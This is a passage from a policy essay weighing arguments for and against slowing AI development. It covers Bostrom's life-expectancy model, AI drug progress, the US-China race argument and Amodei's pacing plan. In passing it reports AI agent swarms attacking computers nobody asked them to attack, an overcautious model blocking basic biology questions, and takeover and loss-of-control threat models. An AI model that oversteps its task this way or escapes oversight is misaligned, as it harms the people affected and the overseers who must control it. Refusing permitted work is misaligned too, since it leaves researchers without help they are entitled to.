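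One reader of the paper proposed a grimmer deal, in which someone kills 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous, even though it is better than the gamble if you care at all about future generations, because the survivors can have children.

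Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same. Both replies are reasonable, but the second helps his critics. If it matters how people come to die, adding up life-years can't settle whether a risk is acceptable, and it may also matter whether people agreed to it.

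Patients agree to surgery, but Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step. A defender of speed could answer that nobody consented to cancer or old age either, and that a healthy majority might vote to let a sick minority die. The second point is a real problem for majority rule, but the first doesn't justify acting without consent, just as a patient's disease doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate against the patient's will.

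Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long for better odds. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier. This humane argument is uncomfortable for critics who are young, healthy and well paid, but it assumes that the benefits would reach the poor. A reader of *The costs of caution*, an essay about what is lost by slowing AI down, asked why the companies that own these systems would look after the poor and sick.

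### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. At 20, she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. For carriers like her, the risk of breast cancer reaches one in four by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is now 35, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries, which ended her chance of having children naturally. When she was a student, Dario Amodei advised her on using AI to detect cancer.

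In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she explained why she hopes for delays. She doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it". She would cheer for more powerful AI if cures were all it brought, but she thinks it is moving too fast for anyone to make sure its other effects are good.

Her example is Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 model. The company feared that people would use it to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down completely. Whether or not these reactions were excessive, patients gain little from a powerful model that its maker has to switch off, so some safety work is needed before the cures can arrive.

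Pierson concludes that she will "wait a little longer for a cure", even if that means losing her fertility. Her essay is good evidence that not everyone at high risk wants faster AI development. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's trade, because she thinks the cure is unlikely to come soon and so, by her own estimate, gives up little by waiting. A patient with six months to live who believed Amodei's forecast could reasonably choose differently. Part of Pierson's worry would remain even if the forecast were right. The biomedical writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026), thinks that fears about AI are largely about losing agency and purpose, which no drug would fix.

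### What patients have received so far

In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes him and notes that investors and companies put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024.

This isn't because AI has stood still. In mathematics and coding it has made remarkable progress, as Pierson acknowledges in her essay.

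No drug that AI discovered or designed has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, 2026. At least two earlier candidates failed in human trials, one in the first phase and one in the second.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. Its late-stage trials covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). It also beat a rival pill in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

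That would be good news for people with psoriasis, but the disease is rarely fatal. It's also debatable whether AI discovered the drug. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. So no approved AI-discovered drug yet exists whose effect on death rates anyone could measure.

Counting drug approvals understates what AI has done for medicine. Pierson mentions programs that match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis, and one of her students recently made a medical discovery with AI's help. A drug now near approval began development long before the current models existed, so it's too early to judge those models by the drugs on the market. But supporters of speed can't point to saved lives yet, so their argument about the invisible graveyard still depends on a forecast.

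### Whether trials are the bottleneck

Checking an answer is faster in mathematics than in medicine. A computer can check a proof, so AI systems can try an idea, fail and try again millions of times. Experiments on cells and patients can't be hurried. Transformer makes the same point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which worked so well because biologists had already spent decades building a large, clean database of protein structures. There is no such database for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases, and much of the missing data has to come from watching people fall ill and recover.

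Drugs must then go through human trials. According to FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 percent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder pass the third, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials pass all three. The three phases can take more than six years. A trial that has to show patients stay in remission for five years can't be finished sooner than that. As Teslo told Transformer, improving a drug's chance of working doesn't shorten the time needed to prove that it works.

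She is right about that kind of trial, but better drugs would still save time. If AI could pick candidates that usually work, researchers would waste fewer years on the other 93 or 94. A trial can also detect a very large benefit sooner, and with fewer patients, than a small one. Amodei expects many treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and wants regulators to be ready to approve them faster. Both he and Teslo would like trials to use earlier signs of success, such as a change in a blood test, instead of waiting for patients to die. AI might help find those signs, but it would first need data from ordinary trials.

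Delaying AI can lead to deaths even when drug trials are slow, though critics of the AI companies often talk as if slow trials made delay harmless. Suppose AI discovers a drug that then needs six years of trials. If the discovery comes a year later, so does the cure, and a year's worth of patients die in between. Delay does little harm only if the discovery would have had to wait anyway for laboratories, trial places or data. That currently seems true of much cancer research. It would become less true if governments and companies collected better data and made trials faster, which they could do during a slowdown in AI.

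Slow medical progress after launch would also barely change Bostrom's result. Bostrom grants that clinical trials would hold back medical gains from systems just short of AGI, but his main models assume that death rates drop as soon as superintelligence launches. If the treatments took another 20 years to arrive, about 40 percent of the people alive at launch would die first. The acceptable risk in the simple model would still fall only from 97 percent to about 95 percent, because 20 years is short compared with the promised 1,400 years of life.

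Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence would matter much more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. So anyone who wants to save lives has a reason to favor medical AI over a general race to superintelligence. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) argues for roughly this, calling for AI work to shift from self-improvement to curing cancer.

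A commenter on *The costs of caution* also argued that caution about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need not delay other useful kinds of AI. But another commenter warned that a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would itself be extremely dangerous. General models are also already part of medical research. Pierson's students used to write code to analyze their data, but now they describe what they want in plain English and AI does the rest.

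## The case for building advanced AI before rival states

Many people in Washington and in the AI companies think a country can't wait for advanced AI, because a rival that gets it first might never let anyone else catch up. Emma Pierson, by contrast, can wait a few more years for a cancer cure and still take it when it arrives. A government that doubted every forecast about AI curing cancer could still decide it had to hurry to keep a rival from getting advanced AI first.

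### Five premises

Two philosophers who reject the argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, state it more carefully than most of its supporters do. With one step added that they treat separately, it goes like this:

1. Someone can build advanced AI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive, or at least a lasting, advantage over everyone else.
3. A rival state is trying to build it, or soon will be.
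4. The rival's victory would be far worse than ours.
5. If we slow down alone, we hand the rival the lead.

So we should build it first. A country that accepts this will prioritize slowing the other side's developers and avoiding anything that slows its own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome to show how supporters of racing see the choice. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the other side does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both sides race and end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. The scores only rank the outcomes, and the ranking is open to dispute. If racing is so dangerous that a country would do worse by racing alone than if both sides held back, then a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same.

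The case for building advanced AI first depends most on the claim that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the advantage is not decisive, a country that comes second can catch up later, and the other nations together can resist the winner. Losing would still do harm, but countries lose technological contests fairly often and survive.

The claim that the rival's victory would be worse has a selfish version and a moral one. The selfish version, that Chinese domination would be worse for Americans than American domination, is enough for an American. Someone in Brazil or Kenya has no reason to care about that and would need the moral version, which has to explain why an American victory is better for the world.

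The argument against slowing down applies only to a country that slows down alone, so its supporters also have to show that rival states could not reach a workable agreement to slow down together.

They also assume that the builders stay in control of the AI. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if a datacenter full of AI geniuses chose to take over the world, it would have "a fairly good shot" at succeeding. Anyone confident about the decisive advantage should therefore be especially worried about control. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that racing for such an advantage is against American security interests, whatever one's ethics.

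If each of the five premises is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. That is high enough to justify precautions against a permanent dictatorship, but it is much weaker support for a measure that could itself cause a catastrophe.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known full statement of the argument in June 2024, in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 or 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

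Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The comparison is useful for showing that a winner doesn't need magical weapons. But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. To address this, he needs further claims, such as that tiny drones could find and sabotage a rival's nuclear forces, and these are much more speculative than anything the 1991 war supports.

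He thought in 2024 that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, but he warned readers not to count China out. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole United States has, and he thought its spies could easily steal American methods. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China, estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months ahead".

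Aschenbrenner argues against a Chinese victory on the grounds that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would never face a coup or a revolt, so nobody could correct the dictator's mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on American values being superior. He writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, which is close to Karl Popper's reasoning. But the argument applies to anyone who holds that much power, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find it difficult to resist using it. He places his hope in the American constitutional tradition, so his case depends on that tradition surviving an American victory.

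### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that people who worry about AI safety, though they usually oppose racing, should want a big lead, because a leader who is two years ahead can stop for six months to make its systems safe, which is impossible with a lead of only two months. Amodei made the same argument in early 2025 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that the United States could perhaps spend six months on safety if it were two years ahead, though he called those who warn that China will "just jump ahead" if America slows itself down "absolutely correct".

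This plan is sensible for a country with a two-year lead. A country that is several months ahead could lose its whole lead by pausing for six months, so on these figures the United States would first have to widen the gap. Amodei proposes denying China advanced chips, because holding a rival back widens the gap without taking time from safety work. In its paper, Anthropic hopes that stricter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

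Even then, somebody would have to decide to give up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive. A government that believed him would find it hard to give up six months, because it could always find a reason to get a little further ahead first.

He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could secretly start a crash program and win before the other noticed. Amodei was also skeptical of cooperation in 2025, but less firmly. He thought convincing evidence of danger might persuade both powers to pause, and told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to produce that evidence.

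In September 2026, when Amodei himself called for pacing, critics used the race argument against him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the free, downloadable model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. But the two don't fit together well, because China can download a free American model as easily as anyone. Giving away the best model would give up the lead that reaching superintelligence first is supposed to bring.

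### Leads that matter without a finish line

Some versions of the argument don't depend on a final victory. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because only the finishing order matters and nobody can reverse it. Their example of an indefinite race is the British and German competition to build battleships before the First World War. Either side could always build more ships, but each feared being weaker at any moment.

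They think AI is a race of this second kind, and that even a short Chinese lead would be dangerous. Leaders who believe their position is about to get worse may feel they must fight now or never, a feeling Prasad and Welch call "temporal claustrophobia". If China caught up with the United States and didn't expect that to last, Xi Jinping might decide to attack Taiwan while he could.

But a growing American lead could produce the same feeling. One of their own examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because Japanese leaders expected their country to become more dependent on it every year. China would be in a similar position if it watched America pull steadily ahead. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

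A country also has less reason to take huge risks in an indefinite race, because it can recover if it falls behind. Prasad and Welch seem to accept this, since they make an exception for existential safety concerns that become "overwhelming". Their argument is a good one for investing steadily in AI, but it does little to justify skipping a safety test.

### Vance and the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The future of AI, he said, would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *Read*). He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their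 armies and surveillance, and vowed to block them (Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). More than 60 nations signed the summit's statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

Vance sounds like Aschenbrenner when he talks about China, but he disagrees with him about AI. In the same speech he said that AI "will never replace human beings". The White House plan that followed in July also describes AI as complementing American workers, not replacing them. The decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes would come from billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would replace many people. If Vance is right about the technology, the contest is an ordinary industrial one over exports, standards and jobs. These are worth winning, but a country that fell behind because it spent a few months on safety testing could catch up later.

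The plan is less dismissive of safety than the speech. It calls for research on controlling AI and for the government to test leading models for national security risks. So even an administration that wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, as President Trump puts it at the front of the document, thinks it can pursue that goal with some checks in place.

### Winning first and sharing later

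Amodei proposes that an entente of democracies first gain the advantage in AI and then share the abundance it produces. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner similarly proposes that, once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons.

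Amodei updated the plan in June 2026. Coalition members would share chips freely among themselves, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

The coalition's promise to share gives other countries a reason to join. It is also much of the reason outsiders have to think the coalition's victory would be good for the world, so if the promise is worthless, the moral form of the argument is much weaker.

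A promise like this is hard to believe because the winner would have to keep it after it no longer needs anything from anyone. Aschenbrenner points to the nuclear nonproliferation regime as proof that such a deal can work. But in a note to the same chapter, he explains that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads. Each could still punish the other for cheating, which would not be possible against a state with a decisive advantage.

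China would also have trouble telling what it was being offered. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference in its affairs, while Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to get uncensored information past autocratic governments. He imagines every dissident having an AI adviser as skilled as the activists who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, admires the plan because it might lead the Chinese people to make democratic reforms themselves. Many people would welcome such reforms, but the Chinese Communist Party, which would have to accept the deal, would not consider the plan noninterference.

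The promise would be more credible if the leader started sharing before the victory, in a form it couldn't take back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he worried less about Chinese companies renting chips abroad than about their owning them, because the owner of a datacenter can "yank the access" at any moment. A coalition partner that relied on an account on an American AI system could lose access in the same way, while chips on its own soil or the published recipe for a drug would be much harder to take away. Partners could also ask for a vote on the coalition's rules that Washington couldn't overrule.

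Most of these assurances would shrink the coalition's lead. A partner that fully controls its chips could use them against the coalition. Medicines are the exception, since sharing a cancer drug gives up no military advantage. A coalition that wanted people to trust it could start by promising medicines unconditionally, though it would then have less to bargain with.

Even US allies have some reason to doubt that they would share the benefits of winning the race. After the US government blocked exports of Anthropic's newest models, Amodei urged the leaders of the G7 democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter" (AI Directory). The government may have had good reasons, but its closest partners lost access to the technology.

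### What the argument is used to justify

The case is clearest for export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and Anthropic wants the government to close the remaining loopholes, including smuggling and the use of datacenters in other countries. A government can want to keep useful equipment from a rival's army without believing in superintelligence, and Anthropic says in its paper that the Chinese military already uses commercial AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Trying to hold back a country's entire AI industry is a bigger step. It harms many civilians, so justifying it requires something closer to the full argument for building advanced AI first.

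Wanting to win the race doesn't settle whether to sell AI chips to China, because people use the race to argue for both policies. The Trump administration loosened the export controls, and RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) defends this by saying that sales pay for American research, while Joe Biden's restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chains. It adds that Anthropic has a commercial interest, which is true. Anthropic replies that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. If those figures are right, the restrictions haven't yet created much of a competitor.

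The case for faster permits barely depends on the AI race. In its summary of the Action Plan, the White House complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and it wants quicker approval for power and chip plants. Cheap, plentiful electricity is worth having even if nobody builds superintelligence. The objections are also ordinary ones about pollution, noise and who pays for the power lines.

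Under the plan, federal agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and to limit the funding if those rules may make it less effective. The communications regulator is also to look for state rules that interfere with its work. These measures pressure states without canceling their laws, and the plan includes a commitment to respect "prudent" ones. There is a good argument for replacing fifty sets of rules with one national set, but it doesn't support weak rules or none, because the national set could be as strict as California's. Supporters of weak rules or none need to show that stricter rules would make the country lose its lead, and that losing it would be worse than whatever the rules prevent.

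The case for a government-run project depends on nearly all the premises. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to become the country's "most important national defense project" (Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024)). Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government takeover of the leading labs depends on rapid progress, decisive military stakes and AI that stays under control. A government might take over the labs for another reason, such as preventing the theft of a dangerous technology, but then it would not need to speed up their work.

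Justifying sabotage takes the whole argument for building advanced AI first, plus further premises. Amadori and colleagues explain that a state with a decisive advantage could stop every other AI program by threat or by force. Aschenbrenner predicts that states will be tempted to disable each other's datacenters before anyone has pulled too far ahead. He doesn't recommend it, but the temptation follows from his premises, and it is strongest for whoever is losing. If American officials persuade China that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the rest, they give China a reason to attack American datacenters. To justify such an attack, either side would have to be confident that the advantage was real, that its rival was close to getting it, and that no agreement could prevent that. It would also have to believe that stopping its rival was worth risking a war between nuclear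 powers.

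## The case for keeping the promise and slowing down

Dario Amodei wants the cures AI could bring and fears losing to China, but he thinks AI companies are moving too fast. He opens *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, with the promise of abundance, and he still believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. He knows how much the timing of a cure matters, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He wants to slow down anyway, because he thinks the benefits depend on building AI carefully.

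### What changed Amodei's mind

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

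Neither reason concerns China. Amodei now thinks the technology is more dangerous than he used to, but he is no more willing to let an autocracy get ahead.

He still thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two of that work, before models become critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

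This is a good point about laboratory research, but the time had other uses. Before two rivals can agree to slow down, each needs some way to check on the other, and the tools for that take years to develop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the start of that work to 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. A pause in 2023 would have given that work a chance to catch up.

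If Amodei is right about how much a year or two of safety work could achieve now, the deaths that delay causes are a weak objection to slowing down. Bostrom's simple model includes all of those deaths. Suppose superintelligence launched today would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety work halves the risk each year. The model then gives a best wait of about 19 months, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. But if safety work cut the risk by only 20 percent a year, the best wait would be about five weeks. How long to wait therefore depends heavily on whether today's AI models are the "gold mine of insight" that Amodei says they are.

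### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its competitors.
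- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements could run into legal trouble.
- **Coordination with China.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

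Many people who build AI already supported pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for it through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute also wants the United States and China to write guidelines together and work out how to verify them. Most of Amodei's plan needs other companies or governments to act. A commentary on his essay quotes his company as saying that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

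### Five principles for a law

In November 2026 Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, or to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents to the public.
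2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models. Auditors also stage cyberattacks to find out whether a thief could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company can't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
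5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

The government could also stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. This matters because a company can use a model it never releases to help build the next one.

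Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they have followed the rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in Amodei's essay, agrees with both points (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). These positions make it harder to dismiss the plan as an attempt by Anthropic to get weak rules and legal protection.

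### The race to the top

Anthropic has already started on some of this. As an experiment, when one of its models advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend this delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, and that it has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

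Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His best example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

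There is some evidence that this works. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman answered the September essay by promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. A few hours after Part 2 came out, OpenAI announced that it had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay. But Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so Anthropic may deserve only part of the credit.

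Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others when it leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so its rivals race harder toward superintelligence while copying standards that are too low. The 14-day wait supports this criticism, since it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the whole industry. A good example can spread practices that are easy to adopt, but a company that fears losing its place will probably adopt demanding ones only if the law requires everyone to.

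### How much time the measures would buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay may well set Anthropic back against its competitors, but it adds very little time for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

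Waiting periods do more. The figures below all come from models by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, and assume that companies keep to the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. The first two columns are Lifland's estimates, and the last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
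|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are very uncertain, but far below the year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, even a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for each model. The agency in his plan could order that, though companies would fight it much harder than they would a 60-day wait.

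Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85 (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He is right that slowing down a little doesn't help much if the cliff is near. But his comparison leaves out the sick people who need treatments AI might help develop, and the other developers in the race.

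### A middle position or a slower race

Among the competitors, Amodei worries most about China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a slowdown in the democracies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states. If the democracies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate them militarily. In Part 2, Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. His case therefore still includes both the abundance promise and the advantage promise.

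A middle position like this can be consistent. Using a lead to work on safety, as Amodei suggested in 2025, is very different from telling companies to go as fast as they can.

The American lead over China is probably too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. Anthropic has warned that the chance to lock in that lead may not last long, and Qi cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Amodei wants a year or two for safety work, and a slowdown limited by a lead of months can't provide that. Either export controls have to widen the lead a great deal or China has to slow down too. So the plan depends heavily on an agreement with China, and Amodei wants governments to seek one only "to the extent this is possible".

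Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei both accept that China may limit how slowly America can go, but they disagree about whether to try for a deal before or after using up the lead.

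Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with limiting a slowdown to the length of America's lead over China. Suppose America were six months ahead and needed eighteen months to make a system safe. If it stuck to the limit, it would have to go ahead with a system it thought was unsafe. Amodei's position would then differ from the race argument only in pace. It is a middle position only if the lead is long enough for the safety work or China agrees to slow down.

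In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the debate teacher Stefan Bauschard sees a different contradiction. He says Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey their governments. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control and describes military domination as what could happen if they didn't. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks what it means to lead, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. If the time companies may spend on safety depends on the lead, someone has to decide how to measure that lead, and a company that wants to hurry will prefer whichever measure makes it look short.

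### Who should set the pace

Chinese critics doubt the Americans mean to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi quotes, thinks companies naturally want everyone else to slow down when their own lead is shrinking. He predicted in September that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a story that protects investors. China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

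Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed training, so Ma's prediction was too strong, though it wasn't far off if Lifland is right about the two or three days. The charge of containment is fair on chip exports, because Amodei openly wants to hold China back. It doesn't fit the waiting period or the evaluators, which restrict American companies but not Chinese ones. Still, China may not believe Amodei's offer to cooperate when he is also demanding tighter controls.

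American companies might also use the rules against each other. Which companies benefit depends on the rule, so this concern has to be answered separately for each one. A complete freeze would help the leader, because nobody could catch up. If the pause covered only models that advance the frontier, followers could keep going and the leader would lose ground. Audits and risk assessments are easier for a rich company to afford than for a new one.

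Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Anthropic went public in November. Fudan University (2026) describes similar suspicions about a June report in which Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it had reportedly filed to go public. The timing doesn't prove much, because warning that a product is dangerous can make it sound powerful but can also frighten investors and invite regulation.

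Karpf's argument about evaluators is better. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose large fines. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators well instead, they aren't independent. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

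Amodei asked governments in September to require evaluators at other companies, and in Part 2 he calls for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. That would answer much of Karpf's criticism, but only if the law passes. The law should also specify who pays the evaluators and bar them from taking jobs at the companies they inspect. Until then, METR can publish its findings but cannot make Anthropic stop.

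Another dispute is whether the companies should be allowed to agree on a pace among themselves. Competition law normally keeps rivals from making deals to hold back their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". If the government set the limits, the companies would need less of an exemption, and the public would have some say in those limits.

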